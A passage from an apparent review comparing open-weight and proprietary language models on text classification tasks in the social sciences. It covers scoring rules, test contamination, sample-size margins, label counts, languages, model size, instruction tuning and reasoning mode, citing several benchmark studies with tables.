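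| Treatment of blocked posts | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as "harmful" | (250 + 200) / 500 | 90% |
| Left out | 200 / 250 | 80% |
| Counted as errors | 200 / 500 | 40% |

Chou and colleagues used the first rule. It is reasonable for evaluating a whole service, since a platform that deletes every blocked post would catch 90% of the threats. It is a poor way to compare models, because the 250 blocked posts provide no information about the model behind the filter. The rule also penalises the service for every harmless post the filter blocks, so it doesn't favour the proprietary side on every measure.

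The filter also makes different models look alike. In the rudeness test, Microsoft's service blocked 136 posts sent to GPT-5 and 138 sent to each of GPT-4o and Grok 4. These were probably much the same posts, and each blocked post was automatically counted as a "yes" from the model.

Chou and colleagues used a more lenient rule for the open-weight models. They dropped the 62 responses that exceeded the length limit, all of which came from these models. A moderation system that never reaches an answer has failed on that post, so these responses should have counted as errors. The effect is small, but neither rule counted a failure to answer as an error.

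### Test items seen in training

A model can score well because it was trained on the test items. Stoltz and colleagues call this "contamination", and use "leakage" for any feature of an evaluation that gives a model information it shouldn't have. Memorisation is a further step, in which the model reproduces an item from its training data instead of applying a general rule.

Researchers can test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a test item and checking whether it completes the item word for word. Stoltz and colleagues cite a study in which a small Qwen model accurately completed passages from 223 questions in a well-known set of mathematics problems. The check works on any model that accepts a prompt, but a model that fails to reproduce a text may still have learned its label.

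For classification, leaked labels inflate a model's score far more than leaked text does. Millions of tweets are on the web without stance labels, and training on them gives a model little help in matching the annotators, but a public file that pairs each tweet with its gold label can let the model memorise the answers. If a model has memorised the labels for a share *m* of the items and has a true accuracy of *a* on the rest, its measured accuracy is *a* + *m*(1 − *a*). With *a* at 0.70 and *m* at 0.10, measured accuracy is 0.73, and the three extra points are twice Hilbig's gap.

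Both benchmarks rely heavily on public datasets, so contamination could have widened or narrowed either gap. But it affects the comparison only if open-weight or proprietary models memorised more of the data than the other group, so high scores for every model would not be evidence of a biased gap.

### How many texts and tasks are enough

When two models label the same texts, only those on which exactly one of them is right affect the difference between their scores. If these make up a share *d* of *n* texts and the models are about equally good, the 95% margin on the difference in accuracy is approximately

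1.96 × √(*d* / *n*)

With 500 texts and *d* at 0.15, the margin is 3.4 points, so a measured lead of 1.5 points on one task could easily be due to chance. It takes about 2,600 texts to narrow the margin to 1.5 points, and about 5,200 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size.

Using the same texts for both models already makes the margin of error on the gap much smaller. If each model had labelled a different set of 500 texts with an accuracy of about 0.75, that margin would be 5.4 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) credits Miller (2024) with showing the advantage of such paired comparisons for language models, and cites Messing's (2026) finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

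*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven pairs of models that scored within two points of each other on public leaderboards. None of the four statistical tests used could distinguish the models in six of the pairs, and the result for the seventh depended on the test.

Labelling more texts reduces only part of the noise, because a model may answer the same question differently if asked again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Asking each model several times and averaging the results would therefore help. Hilbig asked once per text, so the published intervals don't include this source of error.

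Averages over many tasks are much more precise. Across Hilbig's 16,425 texts, the same formula gives a margin of error of 0.6 points, so chance in the selection of texts can't explain a four-point difference between the two studies.

The choice of tasks could explain much more. In Ibrahim and Zaki's data, the gap between the best proprietary and open-weight models has a standard deviation of 4.7 points across tasks. If the 18 tasks were a random sample of the tasks that social scientists care about, the average gap of 5.5 points would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

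In the matched comparison with Gemma, the gap is 6.3 points on Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks, with a margin of error of about 2.0 points, and 4.0 points on Hilbig's, probably with a similar margin. The 2.3-point difference between the two gaps could therefore come entirely from which tasks each study included. It could also come from four months of progress in the proprietary models, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the two benchmarks give compatible results when similar models are compared.

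### A design that would settle the size of the gap

A better study would prioritize adding tasks over adding texts per task. The gap has a standard deviation of 4.7 points across tasks, so estimating its average to within one point would take about 85 tasks. Each task could use 200 texts to choose the best open-weight model and the best proprietary model, and another 500 to score them. Using separate texts for scoring would keep lucky results during selection from inflating the scores.

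The researchers would name the models before scoring any of them. They would include equal numbers of open-weight and proprietary models, with the best current model from every major developer. They would report one comparison without a price limit and another among similarly priced models, because Ibrahim and Zaki's data give opposite impressions in the two cases.

Researchers would run every model both with reasoning off and with the same generous allowance for reasoning, and would enforce the same list of labels for all of them. They would test several wordings of each prompt to measure how much of the gap depends on phrasing. The open-weight models would run at their original precision on known hardware, with the 4-bit versions as separate entries. The researchers would count unusable responses as errors, report refusals separately, and switch off the provider's filter where the provider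 allows it. They would report both accuracy and F1, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Gemma 4 31B by 2.0 points on one and 0.7 on the other in Hilbig's study.

The texts would have to be newer than every model in the test, and their labels would have to stay private until the scoring is finished. Labelling them would cost more than running the models. At Ibrahim and Zaki's prices, running all their models once over 59,500 texts would cost about $1,800. They assume a human label costs between $0.05 and $1, so labelling the same texts once by hand would cost between about $3,000 and $60,000, and a second annotator would double that.

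## Which classification tasks still show a gap

Newer comparisons give mixed evidence on whether open-weight models trail proprietary ones only on hard tasks. Hilbig's results fit that pattern if "hard" means having many labels. In Ibrahim and Zaki's data, however, proprietary models lead by 11 points on a task with only two labels, and by less than one point on a task where no model beats random guessing.

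### Many labels and long codebooks

Hilbig sorted the 34 political science tasks by prompt length and the number of labels used in the gold data, both of which a researcher can check before running any model. Simple tasks have a short prompt and use fewer than three labels. Complex tasks use at least eight labels or require several yes/no answers about each text. The rest are medium.

| Mean F1 | Simple: commercial | Simple: laptop | Gap (points) | Complex: commercial | Complex: laptop | Gap (points) |
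|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on each task | 0.740 | 0.735 | 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.555 | 5 |
| Average of all models | 0.70 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 5 |

On simple tasks, the gap nearly disappears only if a researcher finds the best laptop model for the task. The average laptop model is still 3 points behind the average commercial model on these tasks, and this average gap is only about 2 points wider on complex tasks.

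The gap tends to be larger on tasks that use more labels. It averages 0.4 points on tasks with two classes and 2.5 points on tasks with many classes or several labels per text. The correlation between the number of labels in use and the gap is about 0.50, so label count accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the gap. With only 34 tasks, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7.

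A proprietary model scored highest on all twelve tasks with seven or more labels. On the other 22 tasks, which have at most five labels, an open-weight model scored highest on 11, counting DeepSeek V4 Pro as open-weight. If those 11 wins had been spread at random across all 34 tasks, the chance of none falling among the twelve would be about one in 400.

The twelve tasks with many labels also have long codebooks, of 47 to 126 lines, while nearly all the others have prompts of 15 to 35 lines. This makes it hard to separate the effect of many labels from that of a long codebook. Only one task, sorting news stories about American protests into four types, has a long codebook and few labels. The open-weight Qwen3 14B scored highest on it, which suggests that the number of labels matters more than the length of the codebook, but one task is very little evidence.

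Neither explanation fits another exception, which is deciding whether a political sentence expresses a causal relation. Hilbig lists this task among those where commercial models lead by the most, but it is a yes/no question with a short prompt.

Macro-F1 may also exaggerate the effect of many labels, because it counts rare and common classes equally. When Hilbig had models sort survey answers into 50 issues, gpt-5.5 had an accuracy of 0.946 but a macro-F1 of only 0.547. If all 50 issues occur in the sample, an issue with a single answer can change macro-F1 by up to two points, almost as much as the average gap on tasks with many labels. A few texts from rare classes could therefore produce much of the gap on such a task.

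### Eighteen tasks, from the largest gap to the smallest

Some of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks have few labels but are difficult for other reasons, so the tasks provide a check. The table gives the best proprietary and open-weight scores on each task. Most of the label counts are inferred from the published scores for random guessing, where a score of 16.7, for example, implies six labels.

| Task | Labels | Best proprietary | Best open-weight | Gap |
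|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 6 | 61.9 | 47.3 | 14.6 |
| Persuasion in short texts | 7 | 72.4 | 60.6 | 11.8 |
| Implicit hate speech | 6 | 59.7 | 48.0 | 11.7 |
| Ideology of documents | 3 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 11.3 |
| Persuasion in conversations | 2 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 11.0 |
| Semantic change | 2 | 84.9 | 76.8 | 8.1 |
| Humor | 2 | 69.3 | 63.2 | 6.1 |
| Indian English dialect | over 20 | 59.8 | 54.8 | 5.0 |
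| Discourse acts | 7 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 4.4 |
| Figurative language | 4 | 92.5 | 88.6 | 3.9 |
| Toxicity prediction | 2 | 63.0 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| Character tropes | 114 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 2.9 |
| Stance | 3 | 75.8 | 74.3 | 1.5 |
| Power | 2 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 1.4 |
| Politeness | 3 | 67.8 | 66.7 | 1.1 |
| Empathy | 3 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 0.8 |
| Ideology of short texts | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 0.7 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 0.3 |

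(Scores are macro-F1 × 100.)

The number of labels explains little of the variation in the gap between tasks. The average gap is 5.0 points on the six tasks with two labels, 3.1 on the five with three, 9.3 on the five with four to seven, and 4.0 on the two with more than 20. The rank correlation between label count and gap is 0.28, which could easily be due to chance with only 18 tasks.

The two benchmarks differ most on tasks with two labels, where the average gap is 0.4 points in Hilbig's data and 5.0 in Ibrahim and Zaki's. Most of this difference must come from the tasks themselves, because the choice of models doesn't explain it. Even against only the kinds of model that Hilbig counted as commercial, Gemma 4 31B trails by an average of 6.1 points on Ibrahim and Zaki's six two-label tasks. Hilbig could choose among five laptop models for each task, but that choice made a difference of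 only 2.5 points across all 34 tasks. Hilbig's yes/no tasks include many fairly direct questions, such as whether a tweet is about content moderation, while Ibrahim and Zaki's include detecting humor and changes in the meaning of a word.

Low scores don't predict a large gap. No model did better than guessing on empathy, so neither group could lead. On semantic change and document ideology, the best proprietary models scored above 80, and the open-weight models were 8 to 11 points behind.

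Longer input doesn't generally favour proprietary models. The average gap is 3.7 points on the six tasks that use conversations and 6.4 on the ten that use single short texts. The two ideology tasks are an exception. Both have three labels, but the gap is 0.7 points on short passages from political books and 11.3 on whole news articles.

### Implied meaning

A rival explanation is that proprietary models are better at working out what a text implies. This fits the gap on implicit hate speech, which by definition avoids openly hateful wording, and could fit the gaps on emotion and persuasion. It would also explain how a task with only two labels can have a large gap.

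The need to understand implied meaning doesn't explain the gaps on other tasks well. Classifying politeness and power in a conversation also depends on what speakers imply, yet the gaps are 1.1 and 1.4 points. The gap in recognising types of figurative language is only 3.9 points, although this may be because open-weight and proprietary models both score around 90 and have little room to differ.

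Emotion seems to give the clearest evidence for the explanation and stance the clearest evidence against it, but both results depend heavily on a single model. Without Claude Opus 5, the gap on emotion would fall from 14.6 to 9.2 points. Without gpt-oss-120b, the gap on stance would rise from 1.5 to 11.6 points, because the next-best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, scored only 64.2. Open-weight models in general have therefore not caught up on stance. Hilbig's results are consistent with this, since no laptop model scored highest on any of the seven tasks about stance or tone, all of which have two or three labels.

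There is also reason to doubt that the emotion task measures how well models grasp implied meaning. Ibrahim and Zaki ran several small open-weight decision models on the same texts. One with 2 billion parameters scored 81.0 and another with 0.4 billion scored 76.6, far above Claude Opus 5's 61.9. Models this small are unlikely to understand emotion better than Claude does. More likely, they trained on this public dataset or similar ones and learned how its labels are assigned. General-purpose models have to guess those conventions, and Claude may just have guessed better than the others.

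The gap on implicit hate speech is also uncertain, because it was calculated without the texts on which GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model, gave no usable answer. The best support for the implied-meaning explanation is therefore persuasion, where proprietary models lead by at least 11 points on both versions of the task.

### Languages other than English

Developers train most models mainly on English, so open-weight models could fall further behind in other languages. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 9,728 texts in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of parliamentary speeches (3 labels), the genre of web pages (8), the topic of news articles (17) and the topic of parliamentary speeches (22). Only the sentiment data were public,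 so the answers to the other three tasks are less likely to have been in the models' training data.

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues ranked nine language models and a fine-tuned encoder classifier on each of 14 test sets. The proprietary models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.1. The open-weight models were Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and a small DeepSeek model, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 had the best average rank, 2.29, followed by GPT-4o at 2.36. The best open-weight model, Gemma 3, averaged 5.71. Proprietary models ranked highest on all four kinds of task, including three-label sentiment classification. But ranks don't measure how many points separated the models, so they can't show whether the gap grew with the number of labels.

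The scores do show how much each model lost when it moved from English to the South Slavic languages:

| Model | Weights | Loss on sentiment (3 labels) | Loss on speech topics (22 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | proprietary | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | proprietary | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | proprietary | 7 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 | open | 5 | 7 |
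| Llama 3.3 | open | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen 3 | open | 7 | 10 |

(Losses are in points of macro-F1.)

Gemma 3 lost two or three points more than GPT-5 but about the same as GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 lost no more than Gemma 3, although none of these languages is among the eight that Meta lists as supported. The change of language therefore adds little to the gap. Hilbig's results are consistent with this. A model that runs on a laptop scored highest on the Spanish tweets, the Italian manifestos and the Greek speeches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on Mexican requests for government information, but that task also has seven labels and a long codebook.

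*Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* (Nemkova, Ubani and Albert, 2025) reports a much larger gap. The models classified 1,000 Telegram posts, 966 in Russian and 34 in Ukrainian, by whether each referred to a human rights violation. With the best prompt for each model, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.84, GPT-3.5 had 0.77 and the proprietary Claude 2 had 0.61. The open-weight Llama 3.2 1B had 0.68 and Mistral 7B had 0.66.

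The 16-point gap between GPT-4 and Llama is almost no evidence about open-weight models in general. The gold labels marked 517 of the 1,000 posts as referring to a violation, so a program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.517, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.68. Llama did essentially the same in three of its four prompt conditions, with a recall of 0.97 to 0.99. With one billion parameters, it was too small for the task, and current open-weight models are far more capable than either of the two models in this test.

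The study is more useful for comparing the models on ambiguous posts. The two annotators initially disagreed on 184 of the posts, and a third person decided the label. With a zero-shot English prompt, GPT-4's F1 was 0.86 on the posts where the annotators had agreed and 0.65 on the disputed ones. Llama's was 0.69 and 0.60, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 5. Nemkova and colleagues write that GPT-4 handled the disputed posts better, but its F1 fell by more than Llama's in three of the four prompt conditions. In the fourth, all of GPT-4's scores are identical for the two sets of posts, which looks like a copying error.

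On the disputed posts, even GPT-4 did barely better than always answering "yes", which would score about 0.62. A text can be hard to classify because its meaning is implied or because people disagree about what it means, and a better model can help only with the first problem.

### Stance in German climate news

*Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* (Puschmann and Meyer, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B on German news. The gap was one point on two yes/no tasks and four points on a stance task, which asked whether a paragraph supported, opposed or was neutral towards a speed limit, heat pumps or climate protesters.

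| Task | Texts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text political? | 944 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Is a given issue present? | 2,390 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Stance on climate policy or protest | 264 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 4 |

(Scores are F1 for the yes/no tasks and macro-F1 for stance.)

Going from two labels to three is unlikely to cause such a change, so this is weak evidence that proprietary models are better at interpreting a writer's attitude. It is weak because 264 paragraphs are too few to measure a gap of four points. If only one of two models is right on 15% of the paragraphs, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is 4.7 points. The human coders also agreed only moderately on stance, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.54 and 0.62.

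Puschmann and Meyer conclude that task complexity should determine the choice of model, but they mainly contrast language models with smaller classifiers. On stance classification, the better of the two small classifiers scored 0.62, ten points below Llama. For someone choosing a method for this task, that difference matters much more than the four points between Llama and Claude.

### Questions about whole collections of posts

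Researchers often want a fact about a whole collection, such as how many posts are angry, and could ask a model for it directly. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados, 2026) introduces 470 such questions about collections of 10 to 1,000 tweets. To answer one, a model has to classify every tweet without being asked to and then combine the results. The tweets came from eight labelled datasets, and the labels supplied the correct answers.

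The proprietary models were the inexpensive GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast. The eight open-weight models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion. On yes/no questions, the best open-weight model beat the best proprietary one on five of the eight datasets and led by an average of 1.6 points. Part of that lead comes from testing more open-weight models and no proprietary flagship.

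Proprietary models led by an average of 5.3 points on the two datasets where a tweet can have several labels (emotions and topics). Open-weight models led by 6.7 points on the two where the label depends on a target, such as stance towards a named subject. These results are consistent with the gap being caused by several labels per text, but not with it being caused by implied attitudes.

Shi and colleagues found that proprietary models did better than open-weight models on all eight datasets when the answer was a number. The best proprietary models were typically off by about 24 posts for every 100 in the collection, the best open-weight models by 28, and a program that always gave the same well-chosen answer by 32. None of these models is accurate enough to count posts this way.

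The proprietary models' lead on numerical questions may also depend on the prompt. On a sample of 120 questions, adding one worked example cut the open-weight models' average error from 35 to 28 posts per 100, while the proprietary models' error rose from 32 to 36. A researcher can avoid relying on the model to count by having it label each post separately and using a program to count the labels.

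### Telling the explanations apart

The existing studies can't separate the explanations because each task differs from the others in several ways. A better experiment would keep the texts the same and change one feature at a time.

Researchers could test whether the number of labels affects the gap by using a codebook with nested categories. Hilbig's task on party manifestos already merges a long list of policy categories into seven broad domains. Each model would classify the texts twice, with one prompt listing the detailed categories and another listing the seven domains. The researchers would then convert the detailed answers into domains and score both sets in the same way. If the proprietary lead were still larger with the detailed list, the number of labels would be the likely cause. Rare classes in the scoring could not explain the difference, because both sets would be scored on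 the same seven domains.

The detailed list would normally need a longer codebook, so the researchers would have to test the effect of length separately. They could give the models the same seven domains twice, once with one-line definitions and once with several pages of rules and exceptions. A larger lead for proprietary models with the longer version would mean that open-weight models have more trouble following a long codebook.

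To test the effect of implied meaning, annotators could mark whether each text states its label or only implies it. Researchers could then compare the gap on the two kinds of text within a single task. Excluding texts whose label the annotators disagreed on would help researchers avoid mistaking ambiguity for implied meaning, a risk shown by the human rights posts.

All this would take more texts than most studies use. Measuring how much the gap between two models changes from texts with stated meaning to texts with implied meaning, to within two points, would take about 2,900 texts of each kind, again assuming that only one of the models is right on 15% of texts.

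## Why gaps arise: size, instruction tuning, reasoning and cost

Proprietary models may lead because they are larger, because their makers train them better to follow instructions, or because they reason more before answering. Cost also matters because it limits which models researchers can afford to compare. Size fits the evidence best, but nobody can test this explanation directly while the sizes of the leading proprietary models are secret.

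### Size

A model's parameters store what it learned in training, including different ways to express the same idea. A larger model can store more of these, which should help when a text and a codebook use different words.

Mehra, Routledge and colleagues (2026), in *FinGREAT*, tested 34 open-weight and ten proprietary models on 483 passages from American companies' annual reports. The models had to assign each passage to one of eleven accounting relationships, such as a dividend, a tax expense or a cash flow from financing. A professor and two doctoral candidates in accounting decided which labels were acceptable. They suspected that the task was difficult because companies use different words for the same thing, such as "dividend" and "distribution".

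The best open-weight models reached 84.1% accuracy, 8.7 points below the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 92.8%. But all the open-weight models tested had fewer than 36 billion parameters. The table shows how accuracy changed with size in the two strongest open-weight families.

| Qwen3.5 model | Accuracy (%) | Gemma 4 model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 36.4 | E2B | 65.2 |
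| 2B | 41.8 | E4B | 74.5 |
| 4B | 69.2 | 12B | 83.2 |
| 9B | 78.7 | 31B | 83.0 |
| 27B | 84.1 | 26B, 4B active | 79.9 |
| 35B, 3B active | 78.5 | | |

(B stands for billion parameters. E2B and E4B are the smallest Gemma 4 models.)

Increasing a model's size helps a great deal at first but much less as models get larger. The last entry in each family's column is a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Qwen's 35B model uses about 3 billion parameters at a time and does no better than the ordinary 9B model, so a sparse model's total size overstates what it can do. Similarly, on Hilbig's political science tasks, the ordinary Qwen3 14B scored 1.5 points higher than a sparse Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters.

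These figures allow very different guesses about how much of the 8.7-point gap is due to size. Qwen3.5 gained 5.4 points between 9B and 27B, or about 3.4 points for each doubling in size. At that rate, a Qwen model would need about 160 billion parameters to match Claude Fable 5.1. Gemma 4 gained nothing between 12B and 31B, and if that is typical, making the models larger would not narrow the gap.

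At least half of the gap comes from one label, cash flows from financing. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on about 69 of the 82 passages with that label, while the two best open-weight models, both Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, were right on 42 and 48. That accounts for 21 to 27 passages of the total difference of 42. Larger models were not reliably better on this label. Gemma 4 improved from 49% at 12B to 54% at 31B, but Qwen3.5 fell from 68% at 9B to 51% at 27B. OpenAI's and Google's cheapest proprietary models did no better, at 56% and 54%. The strongest proprietary models may have needed far more parameters to learn this label, or may just have seen more accounting text.

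Larger models do not score higher in every family. In the older Phi-3 family, the Medium model scored 19.5%, far below the smaller Mini and Small models and below the 21.3% from always choosing the most common label. The model had probably failed to follow the prompt, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

A larger open-weight model did close the gap on another task, Liu and colleagues' citation classification. With reasoning on, the Qwen model with 397 billion parameters matched the best proprietary models, while the Qwen models with 14 and 35 billion fell well short. If Liu and colleagues had included no open-weight models above 36 billion parameters, as Mehra and colleagues did, open-weight models would have trailed by 9.7 points on macro-F1 and 3.4 on micro-F1.

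This is the best evidence that size can account for most of a gap, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the three Qwen models come from different generations and so differ in training too. With reasoning off, the 35B model scored higher than the 397B model on micro-F1 (71.7 to 68.9).

Newer training can also outweigh a large difference in size. On Ibrahim and Zaki's 18 social science tasks, Gemma 4 31B averaged 57.8, while the older Qwen3 235B, with more than seven times as many parameters, averaged 54.1. Researchers therefore can't predict a model's rank from its size alone.

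### Models from the same company

OpenAI and Google each sell proprietary models and publish open-weight ones. Comparing proprietary and open-weight models from the same company removes differences in the developer's skill and resources, but the models may still differ in size, age and training data. The averages below come from Ibrahim and Zaki's published scores on all 18 tasks, and the costs come from what they paid in September 2026.

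| Company | Model | Weights | Average macro-F1 | Cost of a million labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | open | 53.2 | $43 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | proprietary | 57.9 | $122 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra | proprietary | 61.1 | $1,422 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | proprietary | 63.0 | $1,024 |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | open | 57.8 | $55 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | proprietary | 60.0 | $595 |
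| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 64.5 | $3,651 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | proprietary | 65.8 | $856 |

Google's open-weight model scores 8.0 points below the company's best proprietary model, and OpenAI's scores 9.8 points below. Both gaps are larger than the 5.5-point gap between the best open-weight and best proprietary models on each task. An open-weight model therefore does not match its maker's proprietary models just because the maker is a leading company.

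OpenAI's gap looks larger partly because gpt-oss-120b did worse than random guessing on two yes/no tasks, detecting humor and judging whether a conversation is persuasive. Without those two tasks, the gap would be 8.0 points, the same as Google's. gpt-oss-120b is also more than a year old, so some of the remaining gap must reflect progress since August 2025.

Both companies' open-weight models come much closer to their cheapest proprietary ones. Gemma trails Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by 2.2 points, and gpt-oss-120b trails GPT-5.6 Luna by 4.7. The pattern is the same on the accounting passages, where Mehra and colleagues found Gemma 4 12B slightly ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (83.2% to 82.4%) but 8.1 points behind Gemini 3.8 Flash. On that task, the gap between a company's cheapest and best proprietary models was 8.3 points for Anthropic, 8.9 for Google and 13.2 for OpenAI. Each of these gaps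 is about as large as or larger than the one between the open-weight and proprietary groups.

Publishing a model's weights can't make its answers worse. Google and OpenAI have kept their strongest models proprietary, and the gap within each company mostly reflects that decision. Alibaba made a different one and published the weights of a model with 397 billion parameters. On the citation task, this model and Alibaba's proprietary Qwen-3.6-Plus were within two points of each other on macro-F1 and half a point on micro-F1. (Plus may not be Alibaba's strongest proprietary model.)

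Size is the obvious candidate to explain the gap between a company's cheap models and its best ones, but price is an unreliable guide to size. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost four times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash but scored lower, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored lower than the cheaper Sol.

### Instruction tuning

A model that has only been pretrained predicts how a text is likely to continue. If a prompt lists 60 labels, gives a customer's message and ends with "Label:", the model may produce the right label, but it may also write an explanation, give a near-synonym that is not on the list, or invent another message, because all of these occur in ordinary text.

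In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on many written instructions, each paired with a good response. Training adjusts the weights to make each response more probable given its instruction. Many of the examples ask for one item from a list. From thousands of these, the model learns to copy one option exactly and then stop, even when the list was not in its training examples.

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, measured how much this helps by testing 41 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, most of them several generations old. The models had to identify what a user wanted, for example that "Set an alarm for 7am" is a request to set an alarm. The eight zero-shot datasets had between 7 and 150 labels. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, ignoring details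 such as capitalization and punctuation.

The published ranking includes seven models in comparable versions from before and after instruction tuning, although the paper's text gives the number as six. All seven scored higher overall after tuning, by 1.2 to 9.5 points. The table also shows the change on two of the datasets, both made up of commands to digital assistants.

| Model | Overall score before | Overall score after | Change | Change on MASSIVE (60 labels) | Change on MTOP (117 labels) |
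|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.5 | 27.4 | +6.9 | +10.8 | +11.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.0 | 27.9 | +5.9 | +13.8 | +23.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.8 | 63.2 | +9.4 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.5 | 50.8 | +2.3 | −16.6 | +26.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 56.5 | 66.0 | +9.5 | −2.8 | +13.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0 | 62.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2 | 64.4 | +1.2 | −4.6 | +5.8 |

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can outweigh a moderate increase in size, but their results support this for Qwen2.5 and not for Llama. In Qwen2.5, their main example, tuning the 3B model added 9.4 points, while moving from the untuned 3B to the untuned 7B model added 6.2. In Llama, tuning the 3B model added 2.3 points, while moving from the untuned 3B to the untuned 8B model added 14.7.

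The last two columns suggest that tuning mainly helped these models return the exact label. On MASSIVE, where most labels are one or two short words, four of the five models with at least 3 billion parameters got worse after tuning, so they could evidently classify the commands without it. On MTOP, whose labels are longer and more varied, no model got worse and several improved greatly. Untuned Llama 3.2 3B scored 60.4 on MASSIVE and 24.2 on MTOP, and poor classification alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Counts of unusable answers would show whether this explanation is right, but Ganesh and colleagues don't report them.

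Instruction tuning probably contributed to the gap in 2023, when Kumar and colleagues could read only 32% of the answers from Llama 2 13B in their moderation test. It can explain little of the gap now, since developers tune nearly all the open-weight models that researchers compare with proprietary ones. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, the open-weight models' extra invalid answers lowered their scores by less than a point. Proprietary developers may still tune on better examples, which would improve their models' judgement as well as their formatting. None of these studies can separate that effect from that of size.

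### Reasoning mode

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. In reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before giving a label, such as the claim being cited, the source's findings and the labels that could apply. The final label then depends on those steps as well as on the original text. This should help most when the model has to choose between several labels that are nearly right.

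Liu and colleagues ran seven models on the citation task with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised micro-F1 by an average of 6.5 points and macro-F1 by 13.0. Much of the gain came from distinguishing two similar errors, claims that are too broad and claims that are too narrow. Reasoning raised the F1 of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash on these errors by 36 and 37 points. Reasoning helped little with wrong numbers or citations with no supporting evidence, where the models already did well.

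When the researchers rescored the same answers with the nine kinds of error merged into one, leaving only "correct" and "incorrect", the average gain from reasoning shrank to 1.4 points of macro-F1. A model that had chosen the wrong kind of error now counted as right. Every model already scored above 89 on this measure without reasoning, which left little room for improvement. The result shows that reasoning helped the models choose among kinds of error. It doesn't show that reasoning is useless for yes/no tasks in general, though the tests of sentiment and survey answers described earlier also found little benefit.

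Reasoning can also introduce mistakes. One category covers "tortured phrases", nonsensical expressions that replace standard terms, such as "human-made consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". The models tended to correct the phrase in their notes without flagging it and then judge the corrected version, so they missed the error they were meant to detect.

The open-weight models gained more from reasoning than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, and this changed which side led on macro-F1.

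| Macro-F1 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Qwen-3.5) | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| Best proprietary model | 49.0 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 59.1 (GPT-6.1-sol) |
| Proprietary lead | 6.6 | −1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only model that did slightly worse with reasoning on, and a second run gave nearly the same result. It may already reason in a similar way without writing notes, but this can't be confirmed from the study. GPT-6.1-sol has no setting without reasoning. If it had one, the proprietary models might have led by more than 6.6 points in the first column.

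A difference in reasoning settings alone could produce a large gap between models on this task. Qwen-3.5 was level with GPT-6.1-sol, which always reasons, when its own reasoning was on, but scored 16.6 points lower with reasoning off.

Reasoning may account for part of the gap on the accounting passages. Mehra and colleagues switched it off where they could and otherwise used the lowest setting that a proprietary model allowed, so some proprietary models may have reasoned a little while the open-weight ones did not. The task has eleven labels, several closely related, so even a little reasoning might have helped. Reasoning is less likely to explain Ibrahim and Zaki's results, because GLM 5.3, their best open-weight model on average, had the same low setting as the OpenAI and Google models.

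Reasoning models also need enough output tokens to reason and then answer. Ganesh and colleagues limited every model to 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 used all 20 on its reasoning and scored zero on MASSIVE, so that score doesn't measure how well it classifies.

### What training and hardware cost

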